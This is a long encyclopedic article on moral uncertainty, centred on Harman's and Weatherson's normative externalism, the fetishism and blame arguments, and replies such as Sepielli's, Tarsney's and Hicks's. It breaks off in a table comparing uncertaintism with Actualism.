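# Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and the normative externalist view of moral uncertainty

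## The question before 2014: how to act when unsure which moral view is true

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny, with few exceptions, that a person's doubts about which moral views are true make any difference to what she should do. Both wrote against a small literature on the common problem of having to act before one has worked out what is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the money would do in each case and still not know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. She is morally uncertain, which means she is unsure which moral claims are true, even if she knows the non-moral facts.

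The question of what to do in Alice's position is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians of the seventeenth century held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Interest revived late in the twentieth century, particularly in the ethics of abortion, and grew after the philosopher Ted Lockhart published a book on the subject in 2000. Even so, in 2020 MacAskill and colleagues counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length.

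### Two kinds of uncertainty, two senses of "should"

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, uses two examples to separate moral from factual uncertainty. A driver who habitually runs red lights knows that the people she might hit matter morally, but she doesn't know whether she will hit anyone. A meat-eater with qualms knows that a cow is killed for her steak dinner, but she doesn't know how much the cow matters. A better view of the junction would settle the driver's question, but no similar information would settle the meat-eater's, because she already has the facts.

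People who have the facts can also be confidently and horribly wrong. In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) recalls John Newton, the slave trader who wrote "Amazing Grace" and later became an abolitionist. Newton had seen the cruelty of the trade first-hand as captain of a slave ship. He later came to see that what happened on board was monstrous, without having learned anything new about it.

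The word "should" also has more than one sense. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes Anne, who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. In the objective sense of "should", which depends on how things are, Anne should not have given it to him. In the subjective sense, which depends on someone's state of mind (usually that of the person acting), she should have. Both verdicts are true. Some philosophers add a further sense that depends on the person's evidence instead of her beliefs. In that sense too, Anne should have given it to him, because her beliefs fit her evidence.

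What one should do subjectively can differ from what is most likely to be what one should do objectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from Frank Jackson that shows this. Jill is a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best of the three. The standard explanation uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a full cure is worth 100, death −100 and partial relief 90, then B and C come to 0 each and A comes to 90.

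Both sides of the dispute over moral uncertainty agree that the subjective "should" depends partly on factual beliefs. They disagree about whether it also depends on moral credences, which are degrees of confidence in moral claims, from 0 to 1.

### Case B

Harman sets out the argument that they do, before attacking it, using a hypothetical agent she calls B. B is 90% sure that a certain act is a minor duty, so that not doing it would be only slightly wrong. B gives the remaining 10% to the view that the act is gravely wrong.

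A one-in-ten chance of doing something terrible is a large risk to take for a small obligation, even though B's belief that the act is a duty seems a good reason to do it. If the act did turn out to be a grave wrong, its victim would hardly accept "I believed it was my duty" as an excuse. Harman compares B to a homeowner who wonders whether to buy fire insurance. The homeowner doesn't expect a fire, and without one she loses the premium, yet buying is reasonable. Choosing an option because it is safer across the moral views one thinks might be true is called moral hedging.

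We can make the comparison by calculating expected values. Harman gives only the credences, so the values here are illustrative. Let the minor stake be worth 1 and the grave stake *v*, either way.

| | Act is a minor duty (credence 0.9) | Act is a grave wrong (credence 0.1) | Expected moral value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | +1 | −*v* | 0.9 − 0.1*v* |
| Refrain | −1 | +*v* | 0.1*v* − 0.9 |

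Refraining scores higher than acting once *v* exceeds 9. If the grave wrong is five times as weighty as the minor duty, acting scores 0.4 and refraining −0.4, so B should go ahead. At fifty times the weight, acting scores −4.1 and refraining 4.1. If the credence in the grave wrong falls to 1%, the threshold rises to 99, but for any credence above zero, some stake is large enough to make refraining score higher. Weatherson likens arguments that start from a bare chance of wrongdoing to Pascal's Wager, and he distrusts them in ethics as much as in theology.

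"Moral value" here does not presuppose that only consequences count, since a strict Kantian can also rank acts as better and worse. But the table puts 1 and *v* on a single scale, and when the rival views are whole moral theories, it is very hard to say what that scale could be. In Harman's example, a woman with some credence in utilitarianism and some in Kantianism could push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. Utilitarians think she must, and Kantians think she must not. She cannot complete the calculation without knowing how bad letting five die is on the utilitarian view compared with killing one on the Kantian view.

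### What the defenders of hedging proposed

Lockhart (2000) adapted decision theory to moral doubt. His basic rule was to do whatever one is most confident is permissible. Weatherson, then at Brown University, pointed out in his review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, that this modest rule has far-reaching consequences. Hardly anyone doubts that it is permissible to eat tofu or to give money to Oxfam. So anyone with the slightest doubt about eating steak should eat tofu instead, and anyone with the slightest doubt about keeping her money should give it away. Lockhart resisted the conclusion about charity, at least for people who think it probable enough that large donations would wrong their families. He accepted the parallel conclusion about abortion, that in most cases a woman with any doubt that it is permissible should not have one.

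Lockhart's basic rule ignores the size of the stakes. In case B it favours going ahead, because B is 90% confident that the act is permissible and only 10% confident that refraining is. That looks wrong to anyone who finds hedging attractive. To use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong seems better than a 49% chance of committing an atrocity. Lockhart's amended rule for such cases, where rightness comes in degrees, is to maximise expected rightness.

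Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, defended a rule of the same type, on which one should maximise expected moral value. His reason, which Harman quotes, is that people cannot guide their actions by the correct moral standards themselves, only by their own representations of the world. The "should" in his rule is relative to all of a person's beliefs, both moral and factual. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, describes a field whose members shared the presumption that, in some sense, what is right depends on the probabilities of the various moral views. Some of them did not use expected values and held instead that one should simply act on the moral theory that is most probably correct.

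Two other philosophers argued for caution about killing without offering a general formula. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, imagines Douglas, who wonders whether pigs have the kind of moral status that would make it wrong to kill one for dinner. Douglas thinks about it and can't decide. He has other food that he would enjoy and knows to be permissible, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste of pork. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame. On his principle, anyone who knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, or for having someone else kill it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. The principle is primarily about blame, and Douglas violates it even if pigs turn out not to matter. Guerrero considered defining "not knowing" as a range of credences, such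 as 0.35 to 0.65, but preferred to leave the principle vague.

Moller defended a still weaker claim, that moral risk counts for something. He describes Frank, the dean of a medical school, who asks his ten-member ethics committee about two ways to pursue some research. All ten are sure that the first plan is permissible, but four think that the second would be a moral catastrophe. Frank picks the second because it involves slightly less paperwork. If he has done something objectionable, then the risk that the second plan was wrong counted against choosing it.

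Frank's case is ambiguous evidence for that, however, because he has no idea what the four objectors are worried about. His doubt may be as much about facts as about morality, and nobody denies that factual risk matters. Moller grants that the case is unusual in hiding the moral considerations from Frank, and he adds one that doesn't. Sally has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will be severely disabled, though with a life worth living. If she waits a month, she will have a healthy child. Sally reasons that conceiving now harms nobody, since this particular child would otherwise never exist. She thinks it slightly more likely than not that conceiving now is permissible, suspects that it may be deeply wrong, and goes ahead because waiting would be a little inconvenient. Moller thinks that, whether or not she is right about the ethics of conception, there is something to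 criticise even from her own point of view. Her case is a much better test because she has all the facts. Someone who thinks moral risk is irrelevant has to say that any fault lies in conceiving now, and none in taking the risk that doing so is wrong.

Moller concludes from these cases only that moral risk gives a person a reason to refrain, which other reasons can outweigh. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much the person would give up by refraining, how responsible the person is for facing the choice, and whether refraining is also morally risky. He rejects Lockhart's claim that running the risk is irrational. A woman who finds the arguments against abortion weak, and who has strong reasons of her own to end a pregnancy, can reply that she has more reason to go ahead than to refrain.

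### Internalism, externalism and two ways of caring

Lockhart, Sepielli, Guerrero and Moller all accept some form of normative internalism, the view that a person's own moral beliefs, credences or moral evidence help determine what she should do. Harman calls the version about credences "uncertaintism". Weatherson defines the opposing view, normative externalism, as the claim that the most important standards for guiding and judging action and belief are external to the person judged. These standards apply to her even if she doesn't know what they are, has false beliefs about them, or has misleading evidence about them. An externalist therefore can't say what B should do without knowing what the act is.

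Philosophers also use "internalism" and "externalism" in two other debates. On moral motivation, internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it, while externalists think a person could make that judgement and have no motivation. On justified belief, internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be in the believer's mind or otherwise accessible to her, while externalists allow that something she has no access to, such as the reliability of her eyesight, can justify it. A normative externalist can take either side on motivation. The debate about justified belief is closer to Weatherson's, since his thesis covers belief as well as action, but he asks a different question, whether a person's opinions about how she should reason change how she should reason.

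Motivation does enter the dispute over hedging in another way, because someone who hedges presumably wants to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to be. Philosophers call this caring about morality *de dicto*, and contrast it with caring *de re*. On Harman's definitions, a person cares de dicto if she wants to be moral. She cares de re if she wants to keep her promises, help the needy and so on, and these things do in fact matter morally. A man devoted to the honour of his gang therefore does not care about morality de re unless gang honour matters morally.

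In his review of Lockhart, Weatherson gives the example of Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital when a fellow subway passenger convinces her that morality requires an impersonal concern for everyone. She now believes she should instead sit with whichever patient most needs a visitor. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. If the passenger was wrong and visiting the friend was right, Jane cared de re about what mattered, and a stronger de dicto wish to do the right thing would have taken her to a stranger's bedside. She broke Lockhart's rule by doing what she thought less likely to be permissible. Weatherson found nothing to criticise in the visit, and in 2014 he built on that reaction when he objected that hedging requires a fetish for rightness as such.

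## 2014: Weatherson's charge that moral hedging is fetishistic, and the replies

Someone who ignores a real chance that she is doing something terrible seems reckless, even if she turns out to have done nothing wrong. This is awkward for normative externalists, who have to say that if her doubts are purely moral, the chance made no difference to what she should have done. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson accepts this and holds that moral recklessness is not a wrong at all. He admits that the view is unintuitive and spends most of the paper trying to explain away the contrary intuition.

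Weatherson starts with two decisions about food. Carla, baking a cake for a fundraiser, reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is pretty sure contains sweetening syrup, then remembers that last week she had some arsenic in a similar bottle. She thinks she threw the arsenic out but isn't certain. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She prefers steak, and after studying the biology and the philosophy she has concluded that eating it isn't wrong, though she has some doubt about this, as she would about any philosophical conclusion. (A third woman, Agnes, is in Martha's position about an abortion at twelve weeks.) Weatherson stipulates that the bottle does hold syrup and that eating meat is permissible in Martha's world, so if Carla or Martha does wrong by going ahead, her only fault is recklessness. Carla clearly does wrong, and the question is whether Martha does too.

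### The 'Might' Argument

People who think that Martha should play it safe seem to have an argument of this form in mind:

1. Eating the steak might be morally wrong.
2. Eating vegetables is definitely permissible.
3. (Missing premise)
4. So Martha should not eat the steak.

Weatherson calls this the 'Might' Argument and claims that nothing satisfactory can fill the gap. He does not challenge other arguments for vegetarianism. He also sets aside legislation, where there is rarely a safe option, because a legislator who bans meat or abortion risks interfering with people's liberty for no good reason.

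The simplest candidate for the missing premise is a principle Weatherson calls ProbWrong, on which it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong over one that is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of ProbWrong, certain that eating tofu is permissible, and almost certain that eating steak is permissible too, and that she knows all this about herself. Because she isn't quite certain about steak, eating it might be wrong, so by ProbWrong it is wrong. Martha can work this out, so she should be certain that eating steak is wrong, which contradicts her being almost certain that it is permissible. To be coherent, she would have to be certain one way or the other. Weatherson finds this absurd, because the ethics of eating meat is a hard question and being unsure of the answer is not incoherent.

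The contradiction arises because the same word, "wrong", appears in both halves of the principle. Lockhart avoided it by holding that doing what might be wrong is irrational. Weatherson doubts that Martha is irrational but not at all immoral. He doesn't try to refute each such principle in turn, which he compares to Whack-a-Mole. He thinks the intuition behind them is really an intuition in favour of ProbWrong.

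Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, agrees that nothing can fill the gap, but for a reason that helps defenders of hedging. The mere chance that an act is wrong settles nothing until we know how wrong it might be and what there is to be said for it. A defender of hedging who uses expected values can therefore give up the 'Might' Argument without giving up hedging. Weatherson's refutation of ProbWrong is sound, but few of his opponents had endorsed it.

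### The analogy with welfare

Weatherson relies more on a comparison with decisions about one's own good. Ricky has the same doubtful bottle as Carla, but the cake is for himself. Using the syrup would be irrational. Bruce is choosing between an art gallery, which he would enjoy, and an evening of video games with friends, which he would enjoy more. He is nearly certain that welfare consists only of health, happiness and friendship, but he gives some credence to John Stuart Mill's view that "higher" pleasures are worth more than lower ones. He plays the video games. Bob, who gets nothing out of visual art, has a colleague who thinks only personal love and the appreciation of beauty matter to welfare. Bob could easily stop at a gallery on his way home, but he doesn't bother. Weatherson stipulates that both men are right about welfare, and he thinks both are perfectly rational.

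| | Factual uncertainty | Normative uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Prudential risk** | Ricky | Bob, Bruce |
| **Moral risk** | Carla | Martha, Agnes |

Defenders of hedging compare Martha with Carla, since each risks killing something that matters. Weatherson thinks Martha is much more like Bruce. Bruce would be irrational to endanger his health, happiness or friendships for nothing, because his welfare consists of those things. It doesn't follow that he would be irrational to pass up anything that might, for all he knows, be part of welfare.

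Weatherson then asks why Bruce would go to the gallery. He would have more fun playing video games with his friends, and he wouldn't learn anything significant from the paintings. His only reason to go would be that it might increase his welfare, whatever welfare is. Weatherson calls this perverse, because it is healthy to want the things that make up a good life but less healthy to want a good life as such. Likewise, Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and by stipulation she doesn't need to. If she refuses the steak, it can only be because she cares about morality as such, or de dicto.

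The charge against this motive comes from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith held that good people care directly about such things as honesty, justice, and the well-being of their friends and children. He called caring only about doing what one believes to be right "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". Weatherson agrees. A good person dives into a river because a child needs rescuing, and she doesn't also need to think that rescuing children is right.

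Smith was criticising people whose only motive is to do what is right as such. Weatherson goes further and thinks that rightness as such should play no part in anyone's motivation. He grants that this looks implausible but says his argument does not depend on it, because if rightness is only one of the things Martha cares about, her other concerns may override it and the 'Might' Argument still fails. This reply works against an argument that concludes outright that she should not eat the steak. But Moller claimed only that moral risk gives her a reason not to eat it, which other reasons can outweigh, so Weatherson needs the implausible-looking view to answer him.

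### The dean, and what Weatherson concedes

In Moller's example, Frank, the dean of a medical school, ignores four members of his ethics committee who are worried about a plan, because he wants to avoid some paperwork. Weatherson points out that a dean has a duty to reflect his school's policies, so ignoring the committee is bad practice whatever one thinks about moral risk. His main reply is a dilemma. If the four know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't, he is taking a factual risk, and he shouldn't. Otherwise, they differ from him only in their moral philosophy. Weatherson imagines that everyone involved knows what the plan would do, who could complain about it and which principles it would violate. The plan passes every test except Kant's categorical imperative, and the four objectors are Kantians who think they can answer Kant's recent critics. Frank already knew that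 the plan failed Kant's test, and Weatherson thinks the objectors' opinion of the test's importance shouldn't matter to Frank "one whit".

This is convincing about Kantian journal articles. But a plan that nobody could complain about is hard to see as a moral catastrophe, so the revised example leaves out what made Moller's original worrying. Moller's Sally is a harder case. She knows all the facts and suspects that conceiving now would be deeply wrong, yet by the same reasoning, her suspicion shouldn't matter to her either.

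Weatherson makes three concessions that narrow his claim:

- **Cowardice and free-riding.** These are "thick" moral properties, meaning that the words describe an act as well as judging it. A person can decently avoid an act because it would be cowardly or would amount to free-riding, and the risk that it would be can also count against it. So can the risk of violating the Golden Rule. Weatherson denies only that wrongness itself is a further motive on top of these. He expects such risks to be easy to override. Eating meat that someone else has killed might be cowardly, for example, but probably isn't, and it would be a minor form of cowardice. He had once tried to answer Guerrero's case for vegetarianism as well, but he came to doubt that he should, because one can read it as a warning against particular vices.
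- **Souls.** Suppose someone thinks that killing is wrong because it kills a soul, and that there is a non-trivial chance that cows have souls. If she eats meat anyway, she is acting immorally, much like people who endanger others. Her uncertainty is about a fact.
- **Conscience.** Some people make large sacrifices because, they say, it is the right thing to do, and we admire them for it. Weatherson has to say that what really moves them is some value such as justice or freedom, perhaps one that they can't put into words. He admits that this is not how they would describe it themselves.

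He is also unsure whether his view is compatible with a robust moral realism. If there are moral facts much like other facts, someone needs to explain why doubt about them should work so differently from doubt about what is in a bottle.

### Whether a hedger must care about morality as such

Sepielli denies that she must. If Martha has some credence that animal suffering matters, she may care about it to some extent, though less than she would if she were sure. Weatherson says that she doesn't "value" the cow's interests, which makes valuing sound all-or-nothing. Asked why she ordered tofu, Martha would probably say that eating the steak might be wrong. Sepielli thinks she would say this because citing the cow's interests would suggest that she was convinced they mattered. Her answer is therefore no evidence that she was moved by wrongness itself. Sometimes people are unsure only how to weigh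 the things they value. Members of a medical review board, for example, may care about both patients' autonomy and their well-being but be unsure how to weigh one against the other.

Weatherson could answer Sepielli with an example that his paper adapts from Lara Buchak. Annie gets evidence that slightly raises her credence that her brother did something horrible, and she values their relationship exactly as much as before. So what a person values can stay the same while her credences change. But this shows only that Martha's concern for cows need not change with her credence, and Sepielli's point requires only that it can.

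Sepielli also thinks Weatherson concedes more than he realises about thick properties. Cowardice may be easy to override, but Martha might be afraid of doing something tantamount to murder, which is not easy to override. Tarsney (2017) adds in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that if every case of moral uncertainty can be redescribed in thick terms, Weatherson has in effect accepted that moral uncertainty matters.

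Tarsney's main objection turns Smith's own argument against Weatherson. Smith was arguing against the view that a person can judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. A good utilitarian who reads Kant and converts to his ethics will now want to keep her promises even when breaking them would make people happier. Her old concern for happiness can't explain the change. A desire to do whatever is right could, but Smith calls that desire a fetish, and he concludes that moral judgements motivate by themselves. His argument assumes that a good person's motives follow her moral judgements. Weatherson has to deny this, because on his view a good person cares about what in fact matters, whatever she comes to believe.

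Tarsney thinks this is a serious drawback, and an avoidable one. Smith's own theory explains how motives follow judgements without any fetish, and as Sepielli points out, Smith later let the strength of the motivation depend partly on the person's confidence. Jamie Dreier offers a different explanation, on which good people have a second-order desire to care about whatever matters. Someone who becomes convinced that animal suffering matters tries to develop a concern for animals, and once she has it, she no longer needs thoughts about rightness to motivate her. Someone who thinks that it might matter could cultivate a weaker concern. This works better for long-standing doubts than for sudden ones, since Martha has little time to cultivate a concern before the waiter comes back. But it is enough to refute the claim that all hedging requires de dicto motivation.

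MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord addressed their rule to "morally conscientious" people, who prefer doing right to doing wrong and don't mind which right act they do, which is very close to the character Smith was criticising. At least one form of hedging doesn't require such a motive. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, replaces the value that each theory gives to an option with the strength of the person's own desire for it, supposing that the theory is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Martha has a credence of 0.05 that cows matter a great deal. If they do, her preference for tofu has a strength of 50; if they don't, her preference for steak has a strength of 2. Weighted by her credences, these come to 2.5 for tofu and 1.9 for steak, so she should choose tofu. Makins designed the rule to solve other problems, such as comparing values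 across theories, and it is a rule of instrumental rationality only, so a Martha who wouldn't care about cows even if they did matter could eat the steak without breaking it.

### Whether caring about morality as such is bad

Even if the hedger does have to care about morality as such, Sepielli sees nothing wrong with someone who acts directly on people's needs when she is confident of what matters and aims at morality itself when she isn't. Smith's complaint was about people who always aim at morality itself. Sepielli also argues that someone who is aware of her doubts and doesn't hedge has to take what he calls a leap of faith, and acting recklessly by one's own lights is hardly a better motive. Tarsney gives the example of someone who sends back an over-generous tax refund "because it was the right thing to do", which few people would call a fetish.

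Hicks (2019), in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, uses two examples to try to say when the motive is objectionable. Anthony is wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun. He knows what it would involve and says he just wants to do the right thing. Fatima is wondering whether to fail a student for plagiarism, which would be fair but perhaps not in the student's interest, and she says the same. Anthony is horrifying because, for him, anything could turn out to be right. Fatima, like real people who hedge, already knows many clear cases of right and wrong, and she wants to do the right thing partly because she cares about fairness and about her student.

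Hicks also answers the charge using a theory that Weatherson's allies favour, on which an act has moral worth only if the person responds to the reasons that make it right. (Hicks notes that Harman's objection to hedging does not appeal to fetishism in Weatherson's sense.) Roadworks on the way to the shop give a driver a new reason to take a longer route. Hicks argues that moral uncertainty is also an obstacle. It gives Martha a reason to think harder if she can resolve it, and may give her a reason to choose the safe option if she can't. By hedging, she responds to that second reason. Weatherson could deny that moral doubt creates reasons for action, since this is what he and his opponents disagree about, and Hicks grants that such reasons need a fuller defence. Still, the reply shows that the charge of fetishism can't settle that disagreement, because the hedger looks unresponsive to reasons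 created by doubt only if one already assumes that there are none.

Recent critics have challenged the fetishism charge in general. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, distinguishes four things the charge might mean and argues that none of them applies to acting from de dicto concern. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, challenges Smith's original use of it. Lerm writes about moral worth and Bosco about motivation, but if they are right, Weatherson loses the premise he borrowed from Smith. Smith's narrower criticism, of people who care only about doing what is right, is much easier to accept, but it doesn't apply to most people who hedge.

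### From bad motives to false norms

The most damaging objection holds even if Weatherson is right about motives. A man who rescues a child to get his picture in the paper has a poor motive, but he has still done what he should. Sepielli argues that the same is true of hedging, because bad motives may deprive an act of moral worth without making it wrong. Someone who refused to hedge because her motives would be bad would have a stranger fetish than the one Weatherson describes. Weatherson might reply that the bad motive is only evidence against the norm of hedging. But then something else must make the norm false, and he hasn't said what.

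Weatherson argues from an analogy between Martha and Bruce, who needn't go to the gallery. Sepielli thinks this argument needs a principle that Weatherson never states, that a norm is false if people can follow it only from bad motives. Without that principle, Sepielli thinks, a similarity between Bruce's motives and Martha's doesn't show what either of them should do.

The intuitions about welfare are also weaker than they seem. Tarsney doesn't think it would be unreasonable for Bob to make an occasional dull visit to the gallery. He suspects that people side with Bob because the theory Bob doubts is so implausible. Hardly anyone believes that looking at great paintings without enjoying them improves a life. Tarsney suggests comparing two more evenly matched views, one that values pleasant experiences and one that values experiences a person is satisfied with afterwards. These views can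 disagree, since people may remember a painful episode that tapers off slowly as less unpleasant than one that ended abruptly, even when the first lasted longer and hurt more. Someone who is fairly sure that only the feelings matter might sensibly give some weight to satisfaction.

Bruce's case supports Tarsney. Mill's view is more credible than that of Bob's colleague, and it doesn't seem perverse to make oneself go to an exhibition because video games might be a worse use of an evening. But Tarsney's examples mostly show that hedging about welfare is reasonable. That is compatible with Weatherson's claim that Bruce may skip the gallery, which is still plausible.

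Brian Hedden uses the charge in a way that avoids this difficulty. Most of Hedden (2016), *Does MITE Make Right?*, is about whether expected-value rules for moral uncertainty can work. Suppose that someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and can quadruple a world population of 6 billion while halving average happiness. If she puts total and average happiness directly into the calculation, she should go ahead unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness is what matters. She could multiply the average by some large number, but any choice of number would be arbitrary. Hedden then asks why anyone wants such a rule. One answer is that people need guidance, but he replies that looking for guidance about how to hedge is fetishistic, and that a good person wouldn't do it. He only has to claim that nobody has shown a need for the norm, not that bad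 motives make a norm false.

Hedden says that only the motive for hedging is a fetish. He doesn't think it is fetishistic to want to think more about a moral question, especially one about something like fairness or respect. He also thinks good people's motives should respond to their moral beliefs, since otherwise there would be little point in debating ethics. This is more believable than Weatherson's version, but it is hard to see why motives may respond to a belief that animals matter but not, more weakly, to a suspicion that they do.

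Weatherson and Hedden also have to explain why people who are unsure about morality should often stop and think. Weatherson says that we reflect in order to systematise and reconcile the things we value. Hedden says that the true moral theory, whatever it is, will often favour more reflection, because reflection tends to bring people closer to it. Sepielli, replying to Weatherson, observes that nobody doubts that people with mistaken views should think again, and that it is harder to explain why people whose views happen to be correct should do so too. Medical researchers who are right about the health effects of a fatty acid such as DHA still have reason to run more studies while the matter remains unsettled. Sepielli thinks that people with correct views about distributive justice or the ethics of war likewise have reason to keep thinking, simply because nobody yet knows the answer. A person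 who acts on that reason is treating her moral uncertainty as relevant to what she should do.

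## 2015: Harman's argument from blame, and the replies

Weatherson objected to the hedger's motives, and Sepielli replied that a bad motive doesn't make a norm false. Harman's argument, published a year after Weatherson's, avoids that reply because it is about blame. Some people do terrible things while certain that they have a duty to do them. If a person's moral credences determined what she should do, Harman argues, these people would be doing what they should, and nobody could blame them.

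### The main argument

Harman first specifies the "should" that uncertaintists use. It is a moral "should", not advice about how to get what one wants. Suppose Bill has the same credences as B, who risks a grave wrong for the sake of a minor duty, but Bill doesn't care about morality at all. If B should be cautious, so should Bill, even though he won't be. The "should" is also subjective and relative to the person's whole mental state.

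Certainty is then just a limiting case. If B's credence in the duty rose from 0.9 to 1, there would be no risk left to hedge against, and an uncertaintist would have to say that B should do the act, however bad it really was. Harman combines this with a principle linking blame to the subjective "should": a person is blameworthy for what she does only if she subjectively should not have done it. The principle explains why Anne, who gives her husband poison that she takes for his medicine, is not to blame. It also leads to the main argument:

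1. If uncertaintism is true, then being certain of a false moral view exculpates, which means that it frees a person from blame for the wrong acts the view requires.
2. Being certain of a false moral view does not exculpate.
3. So uncertaintism is false.

"Blame" here means blame for the act itself. If Anne carelessly failed to look at the bottle, Harman would blame her for bringing the poisoning about, but not for giving her husband the drink. In the same way, an uncertaintist can blame a fanatic for how he came by his beliefs but, if premise 1 is right, not for the act itself.

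Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, rejects Harman's argument but answers one possible objection to it, that a theory about moral uncertainty needn't cover people who are certain. Someone could be unsure which of several theories is true while all of them rank the same wrongful act above every alternative. Every internalist rule would then favour that act.

Harman thinks her argument also works against Lockhart, Guerrero and Moller. This is doubtful for Guerrero and Moller, because Guerrero's principle doesn't apply to anyone who is certain, and Moller's modest claim about moral risk doesn't imply that a person without doubts should do whatever she thinks is right.

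### Whether false moral views excuse

Premise 2 is the controversial one, and Harman says she aims only to make it plausible. Her main example is Max, who works for a Mafia "family" and kills innocent people to protect its financial interests. Max is deeply convinced that loyalty makes this his duty, and he would be ashamed not to do it. Gail, a gang member, feels the same about avenging a murdered friend by killing someone from the rival gang who had no part in the murder. Harman regards both as paradigm cases of blameworthy people because they know they are killing innocent people, which she thinks is enough to make them blameworthy.

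Harman's original opponent on this point was Gideon Rosen, whom she set out to answer in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011). Rosen argued that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, which requires that she neglected some duty to inquire, such as asking questions or stopping to think. If she neglected it without realising, the same question arises about the neglect. Rosen concluded that blame always goes back to a moment when someone knowingly did what she thought she shouldn't. One of his examples of a blameless wrongdoer is an ancient slaveholder who knows how awful it is to be a slave but lives in a society where nobody has ever suggested that keeping slaves is wrong.

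Ignorance excuses Anne, but Harman argues that it doesn't follow that ignorance excuses the slaveholder. Anne's innocence could be explained by her not believing that she was poisoning her husband, or by her not believing that she was doing wrong. The first explanation is sufficient, and it doesn't extend to the slaveholder, who knows that he is enslaving people. So one can consistently excuse Anne and blame him. But this doesn't show that he is to blame, and premise 2 still rests on our reactions to people like Max.

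Many readers will suspect that Max can't have thought about the matter properly. Harman answers that blaming him only for careless thinking leaves out most of what he did, since he knowingly killed people. She also denies that he must have been careless, because ethics is hard and many people who think about it seriously still get it wrong. Max may have listened to the arguments against him and decided that other people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality.

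### Blame as a failure to care

Harman explains these verdicts with a theory of blame similar to Nomy Arpaly's. On this theory, wrongful behaviour is blameworthy if and only if it results from a failure to care enough, de re, about what matters morally. Anne's mistake shows no lack of concern for her husband's life, while Max's killings show that he cares too little about the lives of innocent people.

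Harman blames Max both for the killings and for believing that they are his duty. It would be odd to blame him only for the killings. In 2011 she proposed that we are morally obliged to believe the moral truths relevant to our actions. Believing that an act is wrong because it kills an innocent person is one way of caring about innocent people, so Max's belief and his killings are blameworthy for similar reasons. Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, applies the same theory to Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but responds to Jim's humanity and doesn't. She is willing to praise Huck for not turning Jim in, but she blames him for believing that he ought to.

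Harman's verdict about Kurt and Louis is more surprising. Kurt sincerely believes that homosexuality is wrong, and he campaigns against same-sex marriage. Louis thinks that same-sex couples have every right to marry, but he works for the same campaign because it pays well. Harman thinks that Kurt is worse, even though Louis knows that he is doing wrong. Mark, who can't marry his partner as a result, can resent both men for working to deny him his rights, and he can also resent Kurt for regarding his relationship as less valuable than other people's. This seems to leave something out, because Mark could also resent Louis for taking money to work against rights that Louis knows Mark has. But premise 2 requires only that Kurt's sincerity doesn't excuse him, which is easier to accept.

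Kurt might have had better views if he had grown up elsewhere, but Harman accepts that people can be blameworthy through bad luck. She thinks a drunk driver who kills a child is more to blame than an equally drunk driver who happens not to meet a child on the road.

Harman raised another difficulty herself. In *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, Harman (2017) allows that a person can have sufficient evidence for something without realising that it is true, and that this sometimes excuses them. On her view, however, failing to realise a moral truth generally doesn't excuse them. Abbate (2020), in *On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact*, points out that Harman doesn't explain the difference.

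Harman's argument differs from Weatherson's charge of fetishism, though the talk of caring de re makes them easy to confuse. In one footnote, she summarises Weatherson's argument without adopting it. In another, she distinguishes her view from Smith's complaint about being moved by rightness as such. She thinks some moral concern has no moral value because it is concern for things that don't matter morally, as Max's loyalty seems to be. Like Hicks, other critics have generally distinguished her argument from Weatherson's. Sepielli and Geyer both reply to her as arguing from blame.

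### Actualism

Harman proposes Actualism, the view that a person's moral beliefs and credences are usually irrelevant to what she subjectively should do. Given the moral theory that is actually true, what she subjectively should do usually depends only on her non-moral beliefs and credences. If Actualism is correct, nothing morally important depends on how to compare the values of rival moral theories.

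Harman tries out the view on several versions of case B, all with the same credences of 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Why it may be a duty (0.9) | Why it may be a grave wrong (0.1) | Uncertaintism | Actualism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Barbara**, a police officer at a shooting range | She promised to practise, and the range is empty | A cleaner is behind the targets | Don't shoot | Don't shoot |
| **Bob**, a father | He promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive | Women should not drive | Don't teach her | Teach her |
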